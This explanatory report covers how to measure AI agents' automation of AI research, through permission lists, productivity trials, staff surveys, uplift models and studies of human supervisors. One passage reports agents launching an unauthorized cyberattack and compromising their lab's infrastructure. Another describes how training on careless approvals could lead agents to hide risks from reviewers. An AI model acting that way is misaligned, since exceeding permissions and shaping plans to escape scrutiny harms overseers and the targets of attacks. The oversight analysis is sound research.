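With *i* at 0.18 and *u* at 0.27, the error rate is about 40% and people detect about 45% of the errors. These estimates are too optimistic if the auditor also misses errors, which is likely when the work is difficult.

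Records of defects found later take less work to collect. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track samples of AI-generated code, data analyses and training-run logs, noting what kind of human review each received and when any defect appeared. If interventions and later defects both fall, the agents have probably improved, but if interventions fall while more defects reach production, the reviewers are probably missing them. This works better for code than for science, because people may disagree about whether an analysis is defective, and the flaw may not appear until long after publication. A company's usual checks may also be better at catching human mistakes than the kinds AI makes.

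Chan and colleagues also suggest software that records how researchers divide their time, including how long they spend reviewing AI output. Dividing review time by the amount of output gives a rough measure of how closely researchers check it. If an engineer's code output rises eightfold and review time doubles, each line gets a quarter of the review time it did before. That could be reasonable if the code is much better or if automated checks catch most problems, so a drop in the ratio is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove neglect.

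Finally, the mix of work has to stay constant. As staff learn what agents are bad at, they may stop delegating it, and the intervention rate will fall even if the agents and people's attention have not changed. To check whether the agents have improved, a laboratory could give each new model the same few hundred old requests, have the same reviewers check the results, and compare how many corrections each model needs.

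### The split of computing power

Some of the other records that Chan and colleagues propose are already in a company's accounts. One is how the company divides its computing power among activities such as pre-training, post-training, experiments, evaluation, serving customers and internal inference, their term for running models, including agents, for the company's own staff. If AI is taking over research, internal inference should grow.

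Internal inference will also grow if the company gets bigger, so Chan and colleagues suggest comparing it with the computing power that serves customers. If internal inference grows from 5 units to 20 while customer use grows from 50 to 100, it rises from 10% of customer use to 20%, so growth in the business doesn't explain all of the increase. The comparison can still mislead, because a more efficient model may do the same research with less computing power, and a surge in sales may lower the ratio while agents take on more work.

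Safety decisions also change how a company uses its computing power. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI reported that, in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) workloads it analysed, computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total. Researchers had mostly moved their experiments to other models, so the large shift in computing power did not show any change in who was doing the research.

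The split is also a poor measure of who makes decisions. If an agent launches an experiment by itself, most of the computing power counts as experimentation, just as it would if a person had launched it. Only the power the agent used to decide counts as internal inference, and that amount may be tiny.

### The capital share of research spending

Chan and colleagues define the capital share as

computing costs for research and development / total research and development spending × 100.

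If machines do more of the work, a larger share of the budget should go to computing and a smaller share to salaries. A company that spends $600 million on computing, $300 million on staff and $100 million on everything else has a capital share of 60%. Companies already track these costs for budgeting and tax, so they can easily calculate this figure.

But the capital share is hard to interpret. If the same company adds a $500 million training run, its capital share rises to 73% even if agents take over no new tasks. Higher chip prices would also raise it, and higher salaries would lower it. Combining the capital share with the split of computing power would separate spending on agents from spending on training, but the result would still cover the whole company, while a level of automation applies to one function of one task. The capital share is better suited to tracking slow change over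 several years.

### Permission lists

A permission list states which actions AI systems may take and how much human review or approval each one requires. Chan and colleagues suggest that it cover things such as changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models and accessing sensitive data. A permission list is the easiest of these records to translate into levels of automation, because the 1978 scale also depends on what the computer may do before a person agrees. The table shows what a list for the sparse-attention project might contain.

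| Action | Rule | 1978 level |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the finished model | Staff make the whole decision, and the agent only carries it out | 1 |
| Choose the size of the test model | The agent recommends one, and a researcher may pick another | 3 |
| Merge a change into production code | The agent proposes the change and merges it once an engineer approves | 5 |
| Restart a failed training run | The agent gives 30 minutes' notice and goes ahead unless someone objects | 6 |
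| Start an experiment costing under $500 | The agent starts it and always reports afterwards | 7 |
| Delete temporary files | The agent deletes them and reports only if asked | 8 |

The actions in the last three rows can all go ahead without approval, so a list that recorded only whether approval is needed would put them in the same category. To separate them, the list must also record whether people get notice, how long they have to object, and what the agent reports afterwards. The notice must also come when people can respond. Thirty minutes' notice of the restart gives them a real chance to object during working hours, but not at three in the morning, when the restart is effectively at level 7.

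The list should also include spending limits. An agent allowed to start any experiment under $500 could start a thousand of them, so the company would have delegated up to $500,000 in spending. A daily limit on total spending would prevent this. The limits would also help outsiders compare companies, since "may start training runs" could refer to a five-minute test or the company's next flagship model.

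Practice may differ from the rules, as Chan and colleagues warn, because managers grant exceptions and reviewers sometimes approve actions without really looking. A company should therefore publish the list alongside counts from its logs. Suppose the list puts merging at level 5, and engineers approved all 2,000 merges proposed last month. If the logs show that engineers opened only 300 of the changes, the other 1,700 were effectively at level 7 or above. A low refusal rate alone would not prove that engineers skipped reviews, since good agents may propose few bad changes.

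Agents can also do things that the permission list forbids. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had launched an autonomous cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. A permission list would not have shown either event, so a company also needs to record the unauthorized actions its agents attempt, including those its security systems block.

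## Productivity trials and staff surveys

Usage records show what agents produced, but not what the same staff would have achieved without them. To estimate this difference, called uplift, researchers can run a trial that allows AI on some tasks and forbids it on others, ask people how much AI helps them, or infer it from a change in output. Estimates range from a slowdown to a fourfold gain, partly because AI improved between studies and partly because the studies measured different things.

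### Old tasks, new tasks and value

People who gain access to AI change what they work on as well as how fast they do it. METR (2026) therefore defines uplift in three ways. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people do the tasks they would have done without AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster they do the tasks they choose once they have it. Uplift in value is how much more value they produce in the same time.

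METR gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and writing code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still splits the day evenly, and now produces four documents and eight code changes instead of four of each. The original output would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. The new output would take 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.5. The uplift in value is somewhere between these two figures. If value is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, an uplift of 1.41.

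The three figures differ more as AI gets faster. If a code change that used to take five hours now takes one, the figures are 1.67 for old tasks, 2.24 for value and 3 for new tasks.

The largest figure is also the easiest to report, because people naturally think about what they did this week and how long it would have taken by hand. Much of that week's work may be tasks they would never have done by hand, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026) compares this to a technology that makes gold 99% cheaper. Someone who then spends 1% of their income on gold would have needed about twice the income to buy the same things at the old price, but the technology has not made them twice as rich.

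METR expects value to fall between the other two only if people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task. Its first trial gave reason to doubt that people know the latter.

### METR's 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, which took about two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

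The developers worked on 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. On those, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and could ignore AI when they didn't expect it to help. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% cut, and experts in machine learning 38%.

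The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they mainly misjudged AI's effect. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also knew their projects very well, so AI had less to add.

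The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, and it is uncertain how far the result applies to other people. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial in which 96 Google engineers did the same task. It estimates that AI cut their time by about 21%, also with a wide interval. Using the same task makes the engineers easier to compare, but none of them knew it as well as a developer knows a project they have worked on for five years. Both trials used tools that are now long out of date, so they are weak evidence about agents in late 2026. It still matters that experienced developers in the slowdown trial used AI for many hours and could not tell that it had slowed them down.

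### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the figures only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even on half of their tasks. Some declined to take part. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% admitted, when METR asked, that they had kept certain tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more people refuse to take part.

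Leaving even a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of AI's effect. For example, a developer might have nine tasks that each take two hours by hand and 10% less time with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Together they would take 38 hours without AI and 18.2 with it, a saving of 52%. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the measured saving is only 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower than the true speedup.

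Working with several agents at once also made time hard to measure. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for an hour while it runs, and spends ten minutes checking the result. The task took either 20 minutes or 80, depending on whether the hour counts. If the same task takes an hour by hand, using the agent either cut the time by two-thirds or increased it by a third.

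*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) gives some idea of how uneven the effect was, though it can't restore the missing tasks. In this reanalysis, the speedup was 6% overall and ranged from 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and the developer.

Other designs also have drawbacks. METR has considered assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop developers from picking tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the results would be less precise. METR's later comparison of Opus 4.6 with Fable 5 avoided refusals only by giving everyone AI.

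### What refusal says about dependence

A developer who turns down an offer of $50 an hour to work without AI clearly prefers to have it, but may still be able to work without it. METR thinks developers refused mainly because they expected AI to save them more time and the lower pay made losing that time harder to accept. Comfort may also matter, since some developers in the first trial found working with AI less tiring. One developer in the second trial compared working by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, which suggests that working by hand is slower but still possible.

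Refusal to work without AI does matter to a company whose emergency plan is to switch off its agents and have staff carry on by hand. The plan also requires staff who are still able to do the work, which the company could check only by testing them without AI and comparing the results with their earlier unaided work. METR's trials compared tasks done with and without AI during the same months, so they can't show whether anyone's unaided work got worse.

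### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys cost little and don't require anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked about value in several ways, such as how long they would take to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value, while the median for speed was 3 times. METR's definitions imply a higher figure for speed, since people can save a lot of time on work that isn't very valuable.

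The respondents may still have overestimated the value. They put their uplift in March 2025 at about 1.3, although METR's trial measured a slowdown in nearly the same months among a different group. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest answers of any group. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

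The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. This is consistent with a large benefit, but METR considers it weak evidence because employers capture most of the value of faster work and some respondents offered more than their whole estimated wage.

Another approach estimates how long finished work would have taken without AI. In an exploratory analysis of transcripts from seven of its staff, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Code sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. Epoch AI had AI models estimate how long the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex would have taken unaided, based on their code. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimate exceeded 24 hours for 8% of the days on which someone contributed, up from 2% a year earlier. These methods don't rely on memory, but they measure uplift on new tasks,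 so both organizations treat the results as upper bounds.

### Anthropic's fourfold estimate

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI model. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects respondents would have worked on anyway, which should exclude Cadillac tasks. But it suspects that many people didn't think carefully about such details. It expects the true uplift was somewhat lower, though it still finds the overall claim plausible.

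Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that nobody outside the company could tell what "4x" meant. It could mean that AI helps as much as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, or as much as having four times as many employees, which is much less useful. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, but any work people did only because AI made it easy would inflate that figure. Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that the multiplier in the first sense was about 1.55.

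Anthropic's follow-up on early staff claims about Mythos Preview is a reason to discount first impressions. Staff had made several claims that the model independently delivered a major research contribution. When Anthropic looked more closely, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

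METR recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers about staff's productivity gains. Managers may see more clearly whether a project finished sooner, though they can be unfamiliar with daily work.

### The 16-person survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a much smaller survey, of 16 employees, when it argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

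METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the lowest answer available in the survey of 16 people was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, they would have given the same answers as if they had all thought it was 1%. The survey couldn't distinguish an alarming result from a reassuring one, so it couldn't support the claim that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

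The survey's framing may also have pushed answers down. Anthropic told staff in the introduction that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a safety threshold, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five people initially chose an answer above the lowest option. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the 11 whose answers implied less risk. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure, but rechecking just the higher answers could only lower the total.

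Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. However, one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct count was 15 people below 50% and one without an answer. In its original review, METR treated this as a significant flaw, but it dropped the criticism from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field in the months after its release.

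Anthropic asked 18 people whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic held no follow-up conversations with them this time, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered these numbers.

### From one stage to the whole project

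Even an exact figure for coding would not give the speed of research, because Amdahl's law still applies. If a task took a share *s* of working time before AI, and AI makes it *g* times faster, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*g*) times as fast. Making the task instantaneous gives the limit,

1 / (1 − *s*).

Making coding instant would at most double a project's speed if coding took half of the project's time, and at most quadruple it if coding took three quarters.

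The same reasoning applies when AI speeds up several stages by different amounts. The table shows a hypothetical project that used to take 100 hours of human work.

| Phase | Hours before AI | Times faster | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Design | 15 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Build | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Run | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| Analyse | 15 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Communicate | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| **Whole project** | **100** | **2.6** | **39** |

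The tenfold gain in building becomes a 2.6-fold gain overall. Better coding agents can now add little, since even instant building would save only four more hours and raise the overall gain to 2.9-fold. If AI made design and analysis three times as fast instead of 1.5 times, the team would save ten hours and the overall gain would reach 3.4-fold. These hours count only people's time, so the team would still have to wait for an experiment that needs two weeks on a cluster.

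This calculation assumes that the project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. In practice, a researcher might use quickly written code to replace some thinking, for example by testing 20 versions of a method instead of working out which is best. Cunningham shows that the bottleneck formula gives the smallest possible gain for people who divide their time well, and that the gain grows as one kind of work replaces another more easily. If AI makes a tenth of the work five times as fast, output rises by 9% if the faster work can't replace any of the rest, and by 400% if it can replace all of it, because people then do only the faster work.

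### Kwa's model

Thomas Kwa's July 2026 model estimates researcher uplift from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code per person, while allowing for replacement. Kwa defines researcher uplift as how many times faster everyone would have to work on every task to match the benefit of AI. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helps only with coding.

The model's substitution parameter, σ, measures how easily code can replace other research work. At σ = 0, more of either is useless without more of the other. Below 1, the two are complements, so when coding gets faster, people spend a smaller share of their time on it. At exactly 1, the split of time doesn't change. Above 1, they are substitutes, and people move their time towards coding because each hour of it now produces more.

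With *s* as the share of time spent coding before AI and *g* as the coding speed-up, researcher uplift is

*U* = [*s* *g*^(σ−1) + (1 − *s*)]^(1/(σ−1)).

At σ = 0 this is the bottleneck formula. Nobody outside Anthropic knows *g*, but Anthropic has published *M*, the rise in code output, which depends on both the coding speed-up and the time people spend on code:

*M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1).

For each value of σ, only one coding speed-up fits an *M* of 8. The table converts Kwa's results to an eight-hour day that included four hours of coding before AI.

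| σ | Coding speed-up | Hours of coding a day | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 1.4 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 3.07 |

If coding and other research are complements, with σ = 0.5, researchers cut their coding from four hours to about 1.4, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI makes them 23 times as fast at coding. They spend the saved time on other research, which rises from four hours to 6.6. The extra code and other research together make them 2.75 times as productive.

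When coding and other work are substitutes (σ = 3), researchers code for nearly the whole day. This almost doubles their coding time, so a 4.2-fold speed-up is enough to produce eight times as much code. Other work falls to less than half an hour a day, but code replaces it so well that uplift is 3.07.

The two cases describe very different laboratories but give similar results, because the code figure rules out the extremes. If code took very little effort to write and were also a very good replacement for other work, people would have written much more than eight times as much. The match is also partly luck, because *M* is 8 here, and small changes in σ around 1 have almost no effect on the uplift when *M* is close to 7.4. At σ = 1 the uplift is *M*ˢ, here the square root of 8.

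The result depends much more on the share of their time researchers spent coding before AI. At σ = 1, the uplift is 1.9 if that share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the share. Anthropic could largely resolve this uncertainty with a time-use study. If the study also showed how much time people spend coding now, it would help estimate σ.

### Objections to the model

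Extra lines of code may not be extra useful code, because AI may write more lines to do the same thing. It did so in METR's 2025 trial, where ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines with AI. Kwa works through an example in which AI inflates the line count by a factor of 1.83, which reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4. He then assumes that AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, and gets an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. He doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two, because code per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level after AI was already writing most of it.

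People also write code they barely need. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the connections between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. His colleague Nate Rush makes a larger allowance for such code. If AI is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of the code has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 than to 8. With Kwa's other assumptions and σ at 1, researcher uplift would then be about 1.6. Rush also thinks no one will be able to tell from a single measure what is happening in the early days of self-improving AI.

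Readers raised further objections in replies to the post. Much of the new code probably goes into products such as Claude Code, which may earn Anthropic money without advancing its research. Staff may also produce more code because it is a visible sign of progress. One developer reported that good product ideas had become the bottleneck, since the team could test many more ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

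Another reply questioned Kwa's reasoning about bottlenecks. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, useful code output could never have more than doubled. Kwa concludes from the eightfold rise in code that the proportions are not fixed. A sceptic could instead accept that they are fixed and conclude that most of the extra code is not helping research. The number of lines is consistent with both explanations. One test would be to have AI delete every unnecessary line from samples of human-written and AI-written code, then compare how much remains.

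Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of 2.5, and he thinks these problems would need to have very large effects to bring it below 2. Rush agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one number. Rush's argument for less confidence is stronger, because two moderate corrections are enough to bring the estimate below 2.

### From faster researchers to faster AI progress

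Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so doubling their speed doesn't double the rate of progress. Redwood Research estimates that research progress rises with labour speed to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. If researchers work 2.83 times as fast with the same computing power, research goes about 1.77 times as fast.

Redwood Research also estimates that two thirds of AI progress comes from research and the rest from larger training runs. Overall progress would then be about 1.5 times as fast. The exponents are guesses, and Redwood Research considers a labour exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Across that range, the same researcher uplift would make overall progress 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast.

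By Redwood Research's calculation, AI progress would double once researchers worked about 5.3 times as fast. Anthropic, using its own estimates of how progress depends on researchers' output, put the requirement at roughly ten times the fourfold uplift its staff reported, or around 40 times. If the staff's estimate were literally true, Anthropic would be close to a doubling by Redwood Research's figures but very far from one by its own.

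## Experiments on supervisors when automation fails

Faster research is of little use if nobody notices when the agents doing it go wrong. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a similar problem in aviation. A Boeing 747 was flying over the Pacific when an engine slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot didn't notice until the autopilot failed. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet, and the crew regained control seconds before it would have hit the ocean.

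This is an example of out-of-the-loop performance loss, in which a person who takes over from automation responds more slowly or less well than someone who was doing the task all along. Kaber and Endsley blame the roles that automation leaves to people. Supervisors watch what a computer does and agree or disagree with it, and monitors wait for a reading to go out of range. Neither has much to do until something fails, and then both may have to run the system by hand. By then they may have stopped watching closely, started trusting the computer too much, or lost track of what the system is doing. They may also have forgotten how to do the work, but that happens over months, so short experiments can't show it.

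Keeping track of the system requires situation awareness. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) divides this into perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. In the earlier example of a training run that hits a faulty batch of data, an engineer might see the error rate jump but not know why, or know why but not foresee that a restart will load the same batch.

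### When an expert system stops working

In a well-known early experiment, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. They compared several levels of automation, which gave participants different amounts of control over the decisions. Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to decide without it.

Low situation awareness went together with slower decisions after the failure, and both problems tended to get worse as the level of automation rose. Reported workload did not differ significantly between levels, so overwork is an unlikely explanation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive thinking. People have to compare the alternatives when they plan a route, but they can accept a finished route without learning why the others were worse. Intermediate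 levels of automation seemed to preserve awareness best.

Kaber and Endsley then tested all ten levels of the 1999 scheme on thirty university students. Coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. Participants were rewarded for eliminating boxes and penalised for letting them through. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so participants needed a strategy. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the computer handed participants full control for one minute at three random moments. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen three times and asked participants what was happening and what would happen next.

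Students did best when they made the decisions and the computer helped to carry them out. They dealt with fewer boxes when the computer also helped to generate options, possibly because considering those options was extra work. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people recovered worse from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the actions. But their awareness was higher when the computer had been selecting among options, the opposite of what the passive-thinking explanation predicts.

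### Eighteen experiments pooled

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the reviewers calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and the outcome. The correlation is +1 if the outcome always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent direction. The table shows the average correlations.

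| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation | Direction in individual experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 unchanged, 1 worse |
| Performance after people take over | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 3 roughly unchanged, 1 better |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 unchanged, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 lower, 4 unchanged, 2 higher |

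More automation helps supervisors while it works but leaves them worse off when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The benefit is much better established than the harm. The reviewers used one-sided tests, which detect only a difference in the predicted direction, and got p-values of about 0.03 for the takeover result and 0.049 for awareness. Two-sided tests would roughly double these to 0.06 and 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

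The correlations also don't measure the size of the harm. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the reviewers ranked the conditions by whether they differed significantly. As a result, an extra second of delay could produce the same correlation as an extra minute.

The most quoted finding comes from the six experiments that crossed the boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that chooses an action. In these experiments, automation's correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and its correlation with takeover performance fell to −0.90. The reviewers think people who choose actions themselves understand and remember the situation better, which helps them when the automation breaks down. In an AI laboratory, the boundary lies between an agent that diagnoses a crashed training run and one that also picks the fix.

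However, only two of those six experiments measured performance after a takeover, and the same three researchers ran both. The −0.90 is therefore a striking result based on very little data. The review better supports its more modest conclusion that no single intermediate level is best for everything. If a safe takeover matters, the reviewers recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions, although this somewhat reduces routine performance.

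An experiment with eight helicopter pilots also supports the boundary. One display showed ordinary navigation information, a second showed the range of possible routes, and a third suggested one route. The pilots used each display in 16 unusual situations. They chose the best solution in 14 of them with each of the first two displays, but in only 6 with the third. They still preferred the display that suggested a route, especially in unusual situations. Researchers' satisfaction with an agent that recommends the next experiment is therefore poor evidence that it helps them choose better experiments.

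### The dispute over realistic control rooms

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. The reviewers saw no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but three experiments are too few to settle the question.

Jamieson and Skraaning thought the reviewers had selected their studies reasonably but doubted that such results apply to complex work. They hold that a nuclear plant differs in kind from a simple system because its behaviour emerges from interactions that nobody can fully predict. They would study complex settings directly and draw design principles from what they find, rather than deduce operators' performance from a general rule.

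*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with a simulated chemical plant. The researchers, from Idaho National Laboratory, wanted to learn about advanced reactors, but few realistic simulators or trained operators were available, so they built an imaginary plant that psychology students could learn to run with minimal training. Full automation gave the best performance when everything worked, but the worst awareness and performance when there were faults. Manual control was less productive but steadier.

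Le Blanc and colleagues also tested adaptable automation, in which operators choose which tasks to delegate. Compared with a fixed intermediate level of automation, it improved performance in normal operation but not operators' awareness or their handling of faults. AI researchers delegate to agents in much the same way, so letting them choose what to hand over may do little to protect their ability to step in.

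Jamieson and Skraaning ran experiments with professional operators in realistic simulations of nuclear control rooms and did not find the predicted trade-off. Christopher Wickens and colleagues replied that these experiments had not properly tested it. A proper test needs versions of the automation that differ enough to change routine performance, and a failure that makes operators take over. If the extra automation did not clearly help the crews while it worked, it is not surprising that losing it did not clearly harm their performance.

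The scarcity of professional crews also limits sample size. Suppose crews miss a fault 20% of the time with little automation and 40% of the time with a lot. In an experiment with ten crews in each condition, about two would miss it in the first and four in the second. A gap of two crews could easily arise by chance, so the experiment would probably find no significant effect, even though the risk had doubled.

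The control-room results are still a good reason not to apply figures from student experiments to trained professionals. Nuclear crews practise for failures, follow written procedures and work in teams, any of which might reduce the harm. The results are less reassuring about AI laboratories, where a researcher may supervise agents alone and may never have rehearsed a failure.

### Following automation that is wrong

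The takeover experiments mostly concern automation that stops. Automation can also keep running but give wrong answers, and people may then show automation bias. They make an error of commission if they follow wrong advice, as when an engineer merges an agent's faulty fix. They make an error of omission if they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when an engineer overlooks contaminated test data because the automatic checks passed.

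Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions can't prevent it. Gawron describes an experiment by Victor Riley in which an automated aid sorted characters into letters and numbers. In a version with pilots, a third kept using the aid the whole time it was failing. Students in another version used it only 35% to 50% of the time, but no fewer of them used it after it failed.

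The first automation failure after a long run without one is especially dangerous. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) attributes this first-failure effect to complacency, but cites a 2003 experiment by Merlo, Wickens and Yeh in which people who had got used to imperfect automation adjusted their trust and sometimes performed better. *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) found that drivers were more aware of their surroundings and scanned the road more widely when the automation made errors than on error-free drives.

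Current agents make frequent mistakes, which may keep researchers alert. Better agents would make researchers less alert, though the overall result might still be safer. For example, if agents make serious errors in 20 of every 100 tasks and people miss 10% of them, 2 errors go unnoticed. If better agents make serious errors in only 2 of every 100 tasks and people miss 60% of them, 1.2 go unnoticed. The better agents are safer unless each missed error does more than about 1.7 times as much harm, which could happen if the laboratory also gives them more important work.

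*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes findings on partly automated cars as mixed. Some experiments found that drivers' workload was at a poor level for safe driving, while others found it similar to that of driving by hand. Automation therefore often leaves supervisors bored, but not always.

### People who supervise AI agents

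*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes interviews that Dhanorkar and colleagues held with experienced developers who use coding agents. To save time, some developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan, and some assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual parts. Developers also became less familiar with the code they had to review, which made even simple problems hard to find and fix. Experienced developers also relied too much on agents when working just outside their expertise, for example in a programming language new to them.

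These shortcuts are sensible if plans are usually accurate and the tests are good. They fail when the plan is sound but the agent departs from it, or when the agent's misunderstanding also affects the tests. The interviews show how developers review agents' work, but not how many errors they miss as a result.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of experts in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 answers from student tests, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for points the AI had wrongly awarded, or concentrating on borderline cases. Some also preferred to check tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which are not necessarily the ones where the AI makes mistakes.

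These design workshops had no comparison group, so they can't show which strategy finds the most errors. They suggest that a rule requiring reviewers to check everything can fail even when reviewers try to follow it. A laboratory with such a rule also has to give reviewers enough time to follow it.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goal, follow the agent's plan, judge whether each step is safe and approve a stream of requests. As they tire, they approve more quickly and look less closely. Relying on the agent also gives them less practice in the judgment they need to check it. On this view, adding more approval requests could make oversight worse.

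They also describe a possible feedback loop through training. Companies use people's reactions to improve their models, so careless approvals can become a training signal. Suppose two agents produce equally good plans, but one explains the risks and is approved 70% of the time, while the other leaves them out and is approved 90% of the time. Training on approvals would favour the second. Without anyone intending it, later agents would learn to produce plans that are easier to approve and harder to judge.

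The experiments on passive supervision support the claim that attention declines during a task. The evidence that overseeing agents causes a lasting loss of judgment is weaker. It includes users' own reports and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as potential. Testing it would require checking whether less attentive approvals change what later models do.

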